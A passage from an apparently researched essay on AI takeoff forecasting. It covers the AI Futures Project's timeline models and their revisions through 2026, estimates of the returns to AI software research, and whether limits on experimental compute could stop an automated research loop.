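The new model replaced the separate guesses for each gap with a single three-stage simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence as compute grows.

The first stage covers coding and starts from the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time (the forecasters also use a stricter version, with 80 per cent success). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this on software tasks. The model extends METR's trend to the horizon that the forecasters think would correspond to an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It adjusts the trend for a likely slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff, for the help AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon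 comes more easily than the last.

The second stage covers research taste. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which must match the best human's taste. The new model no longer requires it to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous.

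In the third stage, AI systems do all the research. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Better taste still helps, because a well-chosen experiment yields more information for the same compute. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where improvements in taste alone, without better coding or more chips, make each doubling of the multiplier faster than the one before. This happens when taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The condition is the same as the one on r, except that the researchers improve in quality instead of growing in number.

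With Lifland's median settings, taste improves too slowly to make successive doublings of the multiplier faster, and each takes 20 per cent longer than the previous one. In the older forecast, each took about 30 per cent less time. The project's conversion formula gives an r of about 0.8 for the new setting, compared with between 1.6 and 2.8 before. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the forecasters based on how fast AI systems had passed through the human range in other skills. The uncertainty is large, though. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and 17 per cent of the simulations are at least as aggressive as the older forecast.

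A one-year takeoff thus went from the central case to a minority one. In the model, the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year was 26 per cent, and the chance of doing so in less than three years was 43 per cent. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI systems that design and build chips or automate the wider economy. AI Futures Project notes that growing compute speeds up takeoff in the new model. Some of its fast outcomes are therefore not software intelligence explosions in the strict sense.

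### Why automated coding moved into the 2030s

The new model also pushed back the start of takeoff. With median settings, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old timelines model to December 2031 in the new one.

About two of those five years came from correcting how much AI was expected to speed up research before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though ideas become harder to find. It also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems between today's and the superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error. Another year came from counting experimental compute as an input to research, one from slower expected growth in compute and staff, and one from other revised settings. The forecasters said that better modelling had changed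 their views more than new evidence had. Lifland had suspected a problem with the old model, and when the scenario appeared his own median was already 2030, later than the model's.

The blogger titotal had already criticised the old timelines model and highlighted its setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The time horizon then reaches infinity on a fixed date, however short it was at the start, and the forecast depends more on the assumed 10 per cent than on any measurement of current AI.

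In reply to this kind of objection, the AI Futures Project argues that the trend must bend upwards at some point, because AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length and a steady exponential never gets there. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show when the trend will bend or how sharply. Kokotajlo found that a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. AI 2027 also has corrections on its own page. A July 2025 note describes changes that moved the median forecast for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half, and a December correction replaced a graph of the time horizon because the original curve had been generated incorrectly.

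The new model kept the weakness. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa showed in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing this one setting could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the matter, and built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33 that does not use it:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

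Here S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 90 per cent of all tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as much human labour. This speeds up research by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.2, because Kwa puts the exponent α between about 0.1 and 0.35.

The assumptions are deliberately cautious. The share f never reaches 100 per cent, AI cannot make up for the tasks it fails at by doing more of the others, and the trend does not bend upward. Even so, the median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, and in most simulations AI software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

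This supports the view that automation is coming within about a decade, but it gives much less support to a one-year takeoff from software alone. In Kwa's model, compute more than doubles every year until 2029 and keeps growing after that, and METR found that this growth adds more to research output than labour growth does. The model also leaves out research taste, which drives the final acceleration in the AI Futures Model. Kwa did not offer his model as a forecast of what happens after full automation.

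### The forecasts during 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought full coding automation would require, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

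By August the forecasters had come to share Kwa's view of the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their original method had "huge weaknesses" and added two others, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that coding is fully automated at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts full automation of coding in May 2028.

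All three methods produced similar dates. The forecasters' overall median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), and Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070. The same update also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The model now simulated the training runs that turn a software improvement into a better AI, and AI Futures Project reported that this reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

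The forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up from AI help was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The scenario's team replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the critic's objection was reasonable because the research loop depends on the speed-up.

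In November that comparison reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI help had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would be able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

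Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. To update the forecast, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. That median moved later when they also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further acceleration from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

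The February date deserves less weight than the others. A model that gave the observed result a chance of less than one in 25 may have the wrong structure, and the few simulated histories that matched the result share that structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. The whole update also depends heavily on one estimate of the pace at one company.

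Other writers thought the reaction had gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but agreed that shorter forecasts were justified. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubted that AI help explained most of Anthropic's acceleration, and suspected that extra experimental compute had contributed about as much. He also objected to the assumption that superhuman AI research would lead to superhuman ability at everything else. Many people who expect slow progress accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think that mastering other fields will require data that researchers can collect only slowly. METR's estimate has no bearing on this claim.

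Tadepalli's objection applies to the 2025 takeoff forecast too. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that once an AI was extremely good at AI research, many of its skills would carry over to other fields. They guessed that extending its superiority to every cognitive task would take an advance about half as large as the one from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. Faster progress in AI research would bring that step forward if the guess is right, but it would not be evidence for the guess.

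## Whether research returns outrun diminishing returns

A fully automated loop accelerates only if the returns to software research, r, exceed 1, meaning that software doubles more than once each time research input doubles. Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all of the research, so economists and forecasters estimate r from past human research. Most of their central estimates are somewhat above 1, but most of the ranges around them include values below 1.

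### Dividing output by input

The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for computer vision, the field in which AI systems learn to recognise what is in an image. Earlier work had found that training efficiency in this field doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. To measure research effort, they searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers with the labels "computer vision" and "deep learning", and counted the different people who had written them. They got a ratio of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Over the ten years, efficiency doubled 13.3 times and the number of authors about 9.2 times:

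r ≈ 13.3 / 9.2 ≈ 1.45

The result depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. A researcher count that doubles 9.2 times grows almost 600-fold, and some of that growth probably came from established vision researchers who took up deep learning. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow count in a new field can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from few people. If the true research effort doubled every 18 months, r would be 2, compared with about 0.9 if it doubled every eight months.

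Dividing growth rates also assumes that efficiency and effort have both settled into steady exponential growth. The method can fail badly when they have not, as computer chess shows. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes by computer and publish how much stronger each new version plays. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in compute, counting about 99 points on the chess rating scale as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests run per day on Stockfish's testing platform. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4.

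They then fitted the whole growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division gave a different answer because it attributes all improvement to extra tests, although a project can improve quickly without more tests while easy ideas remain.

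Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives its chess estimate more weight than its others because the chess data are the best. The estimate also measures the compute needed to run a program, which is closer to what determines the size of an automated workforce than the compute needed to train one. But a chess program is a poor model of a system that does research, and improving one takes computer time for tests as well as human ideas, so the estimate mixes the returns to labour with the returns to compute. An r of 0.83 is also close enough to 1 that the data cannot rule out acceleration.

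### The main estimates

For most kinds of AI software, researchers know only the average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using data. Their initial range for r was about 0.03 to 37. Adding one efficiency growth rate and the corresponding number of authors narrowed the 90 per cent interval for computer vision to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. This interval is valid only if the growth equation is correct, which a single growth rate cannot test.

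Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to three fields of AI, but measured research effort by the number of papers. They estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21 for the latter. The language model estimate counted papers on both natural language processing and deep learning. It is the most favourable result for a software intelligence explosion in any field close to today's leading systems, because the whole interval lies above 1.

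Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms outside AI. The median type of algorithm in one large survey became 28 per cent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of 4. They rightly treat this figure with great caution, since most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm. Taking all the fields together, and allowing for gains that the efficiency measures miss, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the growth of compute.

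Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, makes such adjustments one at a time. It starts from the estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it, on the grounds that training a more capable model helps research more than running twice as many copies of the old one. It then adds 45 per cent for improvements made after the main training run, which brings r to about 4. Davidson and Houlden lower r to 3 because compute for experiments would grow more slowly, then to 1.7 because new algorithms would have to be found without ever larger machines, and finally to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. They allow for values up to three times higher or lower, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that r exceeds 1.

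The large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The doubling for capability matters most and is one of the hardest to check. It is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If a capability gain were worth no more than the equivalent gain in efficiency, the remaining steps would bring r down to about 0.6.

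| Source | Field | Data and method | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Program efficiency and number of tests, 2013–2024; equation fitted to a detailed series | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 (from the standard error) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training efficiency and number of authors, 2012–2022; Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
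| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Amount of data needed and number of authors, 2015–2019; Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | Program efficiency and number of authors, 1997–2018; Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Program efficiency and number of authors, 1998–2018; Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
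| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency and number of papers; Bayesian | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency and number of papers; Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | Judgement based on several fields | 1 to 4 | None given |
| Forethought | AI software after full automation | Estimate for computer vision, adjusted in steps | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (full range assumed) |

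The estimates in the table are not fully independent. Eth and Davidson's guess and Forethought's calculation both rely on the vision estimate by Erdil and colleagues, whose statistical method Ho and Whitfill also used. The estimates therefore agree on values between 1 and 2 largely because they share one way of counting research and one equation. Together, they make a strong case that r for AI software is not tiny and a reasonable case that it is near or above 1, but they do not establish that it is above 1. The language model result comes closest to establishing this, but it depends on how much of the measured progress came from research.

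### Progress that came from growing compute

In every AI field in the table, compute grew rapidly over the years the data cover. If extra compute produced some of the efficiency gains, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution, and r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate for language models shows how much r depends on whether compute counts as a research input. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency in the field rose about threefold a year. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3, above the threshold. But Ho and Whitfill also count compute, with a weight of two-thirds because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending. Research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which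 puts r at about 0.95, below the threshold.

More compute can also raise measured efficiency without new research, because some algorithms save a larger share of compute the more compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

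They also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, a type of network that was standard before the Transformer. The modern design was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, less than 1 per cent of the supposed 22,000-fold gain.

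Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformers' efficiency advantage grew with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. When they extrapolated these results to the training compute of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

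The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A small error in the slope of either curve would change the result greatly, and the total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. But the experiments directly show that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, which is enough to cast doubt on any single figure for the rate of algorithmic progress.

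Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant, at twice the baseline, when measured against an ordinary Transformer of the same size. The first measure shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything new.

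With compute fixed, a company would keep the advantage its existing algorithms gave it, but that advantage would stop growing, and every further gain would have to come from a new discovery. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, and a 100-fold gain is 6.6. Suppose small-scale progress of at most 100-fold were the better guide to what researchers achieved, and the count of papers stayed the same. By a rough calculation, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research returns for language models would then fall from 1.89 to about 0.9.

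That is probably too harsh, since a leading company's compute would be fixed at a very high level, where a new algorithm could bring gains that small experiments never show. But other evidence also suggests a lower r. OpenAI measured the compute needed to match a fixed level of image recognition performance from 2012, and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months, much slower than the nine months used above. If the number of authors still doubled every 13 months, r for computer vision would be about 0.8. Forethought uses this comparison to lower its estimate from 3 to 1.7, and suggests that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware as it became available.

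The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues also bear on whether a fast takeoff needs a new paradigm. The change of architecture from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the progress they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that future progress may likewise depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on refinements. The Transformer was not a new paradigm, but a feedback loop that depended on such changes would advance in occasional leaps, and one large leap in the past is little evidence of how much research the next would take.

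### Gains and researchers missing from the data

Measures of training efficiency usually cover only the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out most of what developers do afterwards, such as reinforcement learning, better prompts and tools that let a model act as an agent. Counts of authors and papers often include the people who do this later work, but the measured gains exclude their results, which makes r look lower than it is.

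The missing gains may be large. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements were equivalent to tripling training compute each year. Anthropic put the yearly gain from better training algorithms at 2.8-fold, so including both would roughly double r. Gundlach and colleagues mention another estimate that moving to models that reason at length before answering was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models also cost much more to run.

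Doubling r would approximately cancel the correction for scale in the rough calculation above and bring the figure for language models back to about 1.7. That result is too uncertain to rely on, because Anthropic's figure is informal and Forethought warns that improvements after training may have steeply diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. Still, it would be a mistake to lower the historical estimates to account for the growth of compute without also raising them to account for the gains they omit.

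Counts of researchers can also leave out people whose ideas contributed to progress. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. That technique owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language leaves out the people who developed it. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly. Including academics would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r, so Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true value may be higher than their estimates. They also acknowledge that academic ideas may matter less than they seem to, because many may not work at the scale of the leading models.

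Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out a neighbouring field causes no error if its workforce grows at the same rate as the workforce that is counted. If the rates differ, the estimate can be too high or too low. People and money also move into a field when it looks promising, so some of the growth in researchers may be a result of the progress it is supposed to explain. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate cause from effect in the chess data and did not find one.

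### The objection that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They found that a steady rate of progress took more and more research in fields as different as computer hardware, farming and drug development. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed their data for the American economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so research effort rose almost thirtyfold while productivity rose about two and a half times. Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies an r of 0.32, and the reanalysis gave 0.25.

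The philosopher David Thorstad bases one of his main arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* on diminishing returns to research. He argues that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine that improves itself should face the same diminishing returns as human researchers, and anyone who expects its progress to accelerate needs strong evidence.

Thorstad's premise holds for software too. Cunningham and colleagues note that, on historical estimates, the growth of algorithmic efficiency slows if the number of researchers stays the same and AI does not help them. An automated workforce, however, grows with each gain in efficiency. If r is 0.32, doubling the quality of the software takes almost nine times as much research, so a workforce that has only doubled is far too small to keep up. If r is 1.4, it takes about 1.6 times as much research, and a doubled workforce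 is more than enough.

Computer hardware shows that ideas can get harder to find while r stays high. Chip makers have had to increase their research effort enormously, but Davidson calculated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson think these numbers may be somewhat too high, because factories also gained from experience and larger production runs, but even half of either estimate would be well above 1.

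The evidence from the whole economy is also weaker than it looks. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together over those decades (a correlation of 0.974) that it is very hard to tell how progress would have gone with a different amount of research. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. The 0.32 figure is therefore doubtful even for the economy, and software research differs from the economy in too many ways for the figure to be much of a guide to AI.

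Thorstad's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not show that one is unlikely. The outcome depends on how steeply research returns diminish, which varies greatly between fields and has so far stayed close to the threshold in the AI data. Forethought observes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and expects AI software to become more like those fields as it matures. If so, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely the sooner AI systems can take over the research.

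### What experiments could add

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data and would now learn more from controlled experiments. People, compute, data and algorithms all improved together in the historical record, but an experimenter can change one of them and hold the others fixed.

One proposed experiment would randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. This would show how far talented people can get without additional hardware. Another would test algorithms that work well in small training runs in much larger ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a modest scale. If small tests reliably predict the results of large ones, automated researchers could try out most of their ideas with little compute. If many good ideas show their value only at full scale, a fixed stock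 of chips would limit how well researchers can recognise new algorithms as well as use them.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. To measure this, experimenters could train old and new algorithms on old and new datasets and compare all the combinations. If better data explained most of the gains, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely, because good data may be harder to produce by thought alone. They add that AI systems might be able to produce such data by filtering existing text or building new tasks for reinforcement learning.

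Experiments with human researchers could not show whether the growth equation holds for a rapidly multiplying automated workforce. Cost is a more immediate obstacle, because testing whether an idea works at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one of them, and only a few companies can afford that. Those companies could improve the estimates without running new experiments. Chan and colleagues ask them to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing internally, which outsiders currently have to infer from published models.

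## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments stops the loop

Automated researchers would have to test their ideas on chips, as human researchers do now. If a million of them share the chips that a few thousand people used before, most may spend their time waiting. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he considers one plausible.

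According to this objection, progress could still speed up at first because better researchers would waste less compute, but those savings would end once they had removed the waste. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each doubling of software quality would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow down on a fixed stock of chips.

### What a thousandfold rise in labour buys

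Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it combines labour L and experimental compute K into a single quantity of research effort, F:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) measures the importance of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits F, and if σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

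Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. Labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed:

σ = 0.5: F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1000) ≈ 2

σ = 1: F = 1000^0.5 ≈ 32

σ = 2: F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)² ≈ 266

If λ is 1, software progress speeds up by the same factors. The table also includes smaller and larger increases in labour, and an elasticity of 0.83, the bottom of the range Davidson finds most likely.

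| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

With a tenfold increase, the columns differ by little more than a factor of two. The elasticity matters most for increases far larger than any company has experienced, so past data are of little help in estimating it.

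*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces labour alone with this formula in the growth equation and works out when a fully automated loop accelerates. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of research effort grows with the software, so (1 − γ) × r has to exceed 1. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than any central estimate for an AI field obtained by fitting data.

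If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits a ceiling. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. But if β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These are conditions for acceleration that continues indefinitely. Acceleration that stops can still matter if the pace it reaches is high enough. A year's software progress would take six months at twice the present pace and 12 days at 30 times the present pace. A few months near the faster pace might be enough for a fast takeoff.

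### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and they inferred it from what the companies buy. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. A company that wants to minimise its costs will buy more compute per employee, and how much more depends on how easily compute can do the work of people. It will buy 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, twice as much if σ is 1, and four times as much if σ is 2. In logarithms, this relationship is a straight line with slope σ:

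ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute.

The data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts for some years, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed. They compared each company with itself over time, so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result.

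During this period compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubtful data. On this estimate compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

The baseline ignores the growth of the models themselves. An experiment that was informative when the best model was GPT-2 may be useless for improving a model trained with thousands of times more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second specification, in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

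E = x × (research compute / training compute of the leading models)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment that uses a thousandth of the compute of a full training run is just as informative, x is 1,000.

In this version, σ is estimated at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

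The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so these experiments became more expensive even relative to wages. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with more staff, they would have cut back on experiments, but experiments took up a growing share of their spending.

### Why the data cannot decide

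Adding the size of training runs to the calculation lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to roughly zero. This is evidence against the baseline, because the estimate should have stayed about the same if the baseline were correct. It does not prove the second version right, since both may be wrong.

The second version also has weaker data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether headcount moved with relative prices after accounting for training compute, which is a very indirect test of whether researchers can replace experiments.

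The baseline estimate is less robust than its standard error suggests. A different method of calculating compute prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the standard error of 0.10 means that σ could easily be 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave a σ of 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second version gave estimates between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the checks, which imply a bottleneck, but the checks all kept the same basic structure.

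Both versions also count workers without adjusting for ability or speed of thought. A company in 2020 could hire more people, but not people who thought 50 times as fast, so the data don't show how well faster or more able workers would make up for a lack of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they want randomised experiments, but ones that vary labour as well as compute, perhaps with AI systems replacing some of the people to reduce the cost. Failing that, companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. The answers would be subjective but would address the issue more directly than 27 observations of wages and chip prices.

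### Why better algorithms may not free up compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment. Whether this relieves the loop's shortage of compute depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments a year, each using 1 per cent as much compute as its largest training run. Its researchers then find an algorithm that halves the compute needed for any given result. They could now run 200 experiments a year at last year's scale. But the company also uses the new algorithm in its largest training run, which produces a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute. An experiment at 1 per cent of this new scale needs as many chips as an experiment did before, so the company can still run only 100 a year.

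The gain multiplies both research compute and training compute in the formula for E, so it cancels out. Chan and colleagues accept this reasoning and conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading training runs.

The conclusion reverses if useful experiments stay the same size. Doubling software efficiency then doubles both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support. Under the production function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ:

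F(AK, AL) = A × F(K, L)

Even if labour and experiments could not substitute for each other at all, research effort would grow in step with software quality, and the loop would accelerate whenever r exceeded 1. This assumes that software gains reduce the compute needed for experiments, which consist largely of training, as much as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. If training and inference efficiency improved at different rates, the slower one would limit the loop.

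A company might also keep its best model at the same capability level for a while and use every gain to reduce the compute needed to run and test it. The company could then run many more copies of it as researchers. It would still need experiments at a new scale to build a more capable model, but these researchers could plan them.

### Learning from small experiments

Much therefore depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Davidson argues that they may not need near-frontier experiments, and could learn from tests that use a shrinking fraction of a company's compute. Scaling laws already allow this to some extent. Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly produce better ways to extrapolate. In the second specification, better methods would raise x. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, which assumes that AI researchers will be no better at extrapolating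 than human ones. If AI researchers could learn as much from an experiment one-tenth the size, they would have the equivalent of ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

The available evidence on algorithms is less encouraging. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research by a University of Chicago team, which found that the algorithmic improvements that helped large models most were, roughly, also the ones that took the most compute to find and validate. Ranking ideas by small experiments would tend to miss such improvements, just as small tests would have understated the Transformer's advantage. However, developers made these discoveries while compute was growing quickly, when they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. Developers with a fixed stock of chips might have found other improvements.

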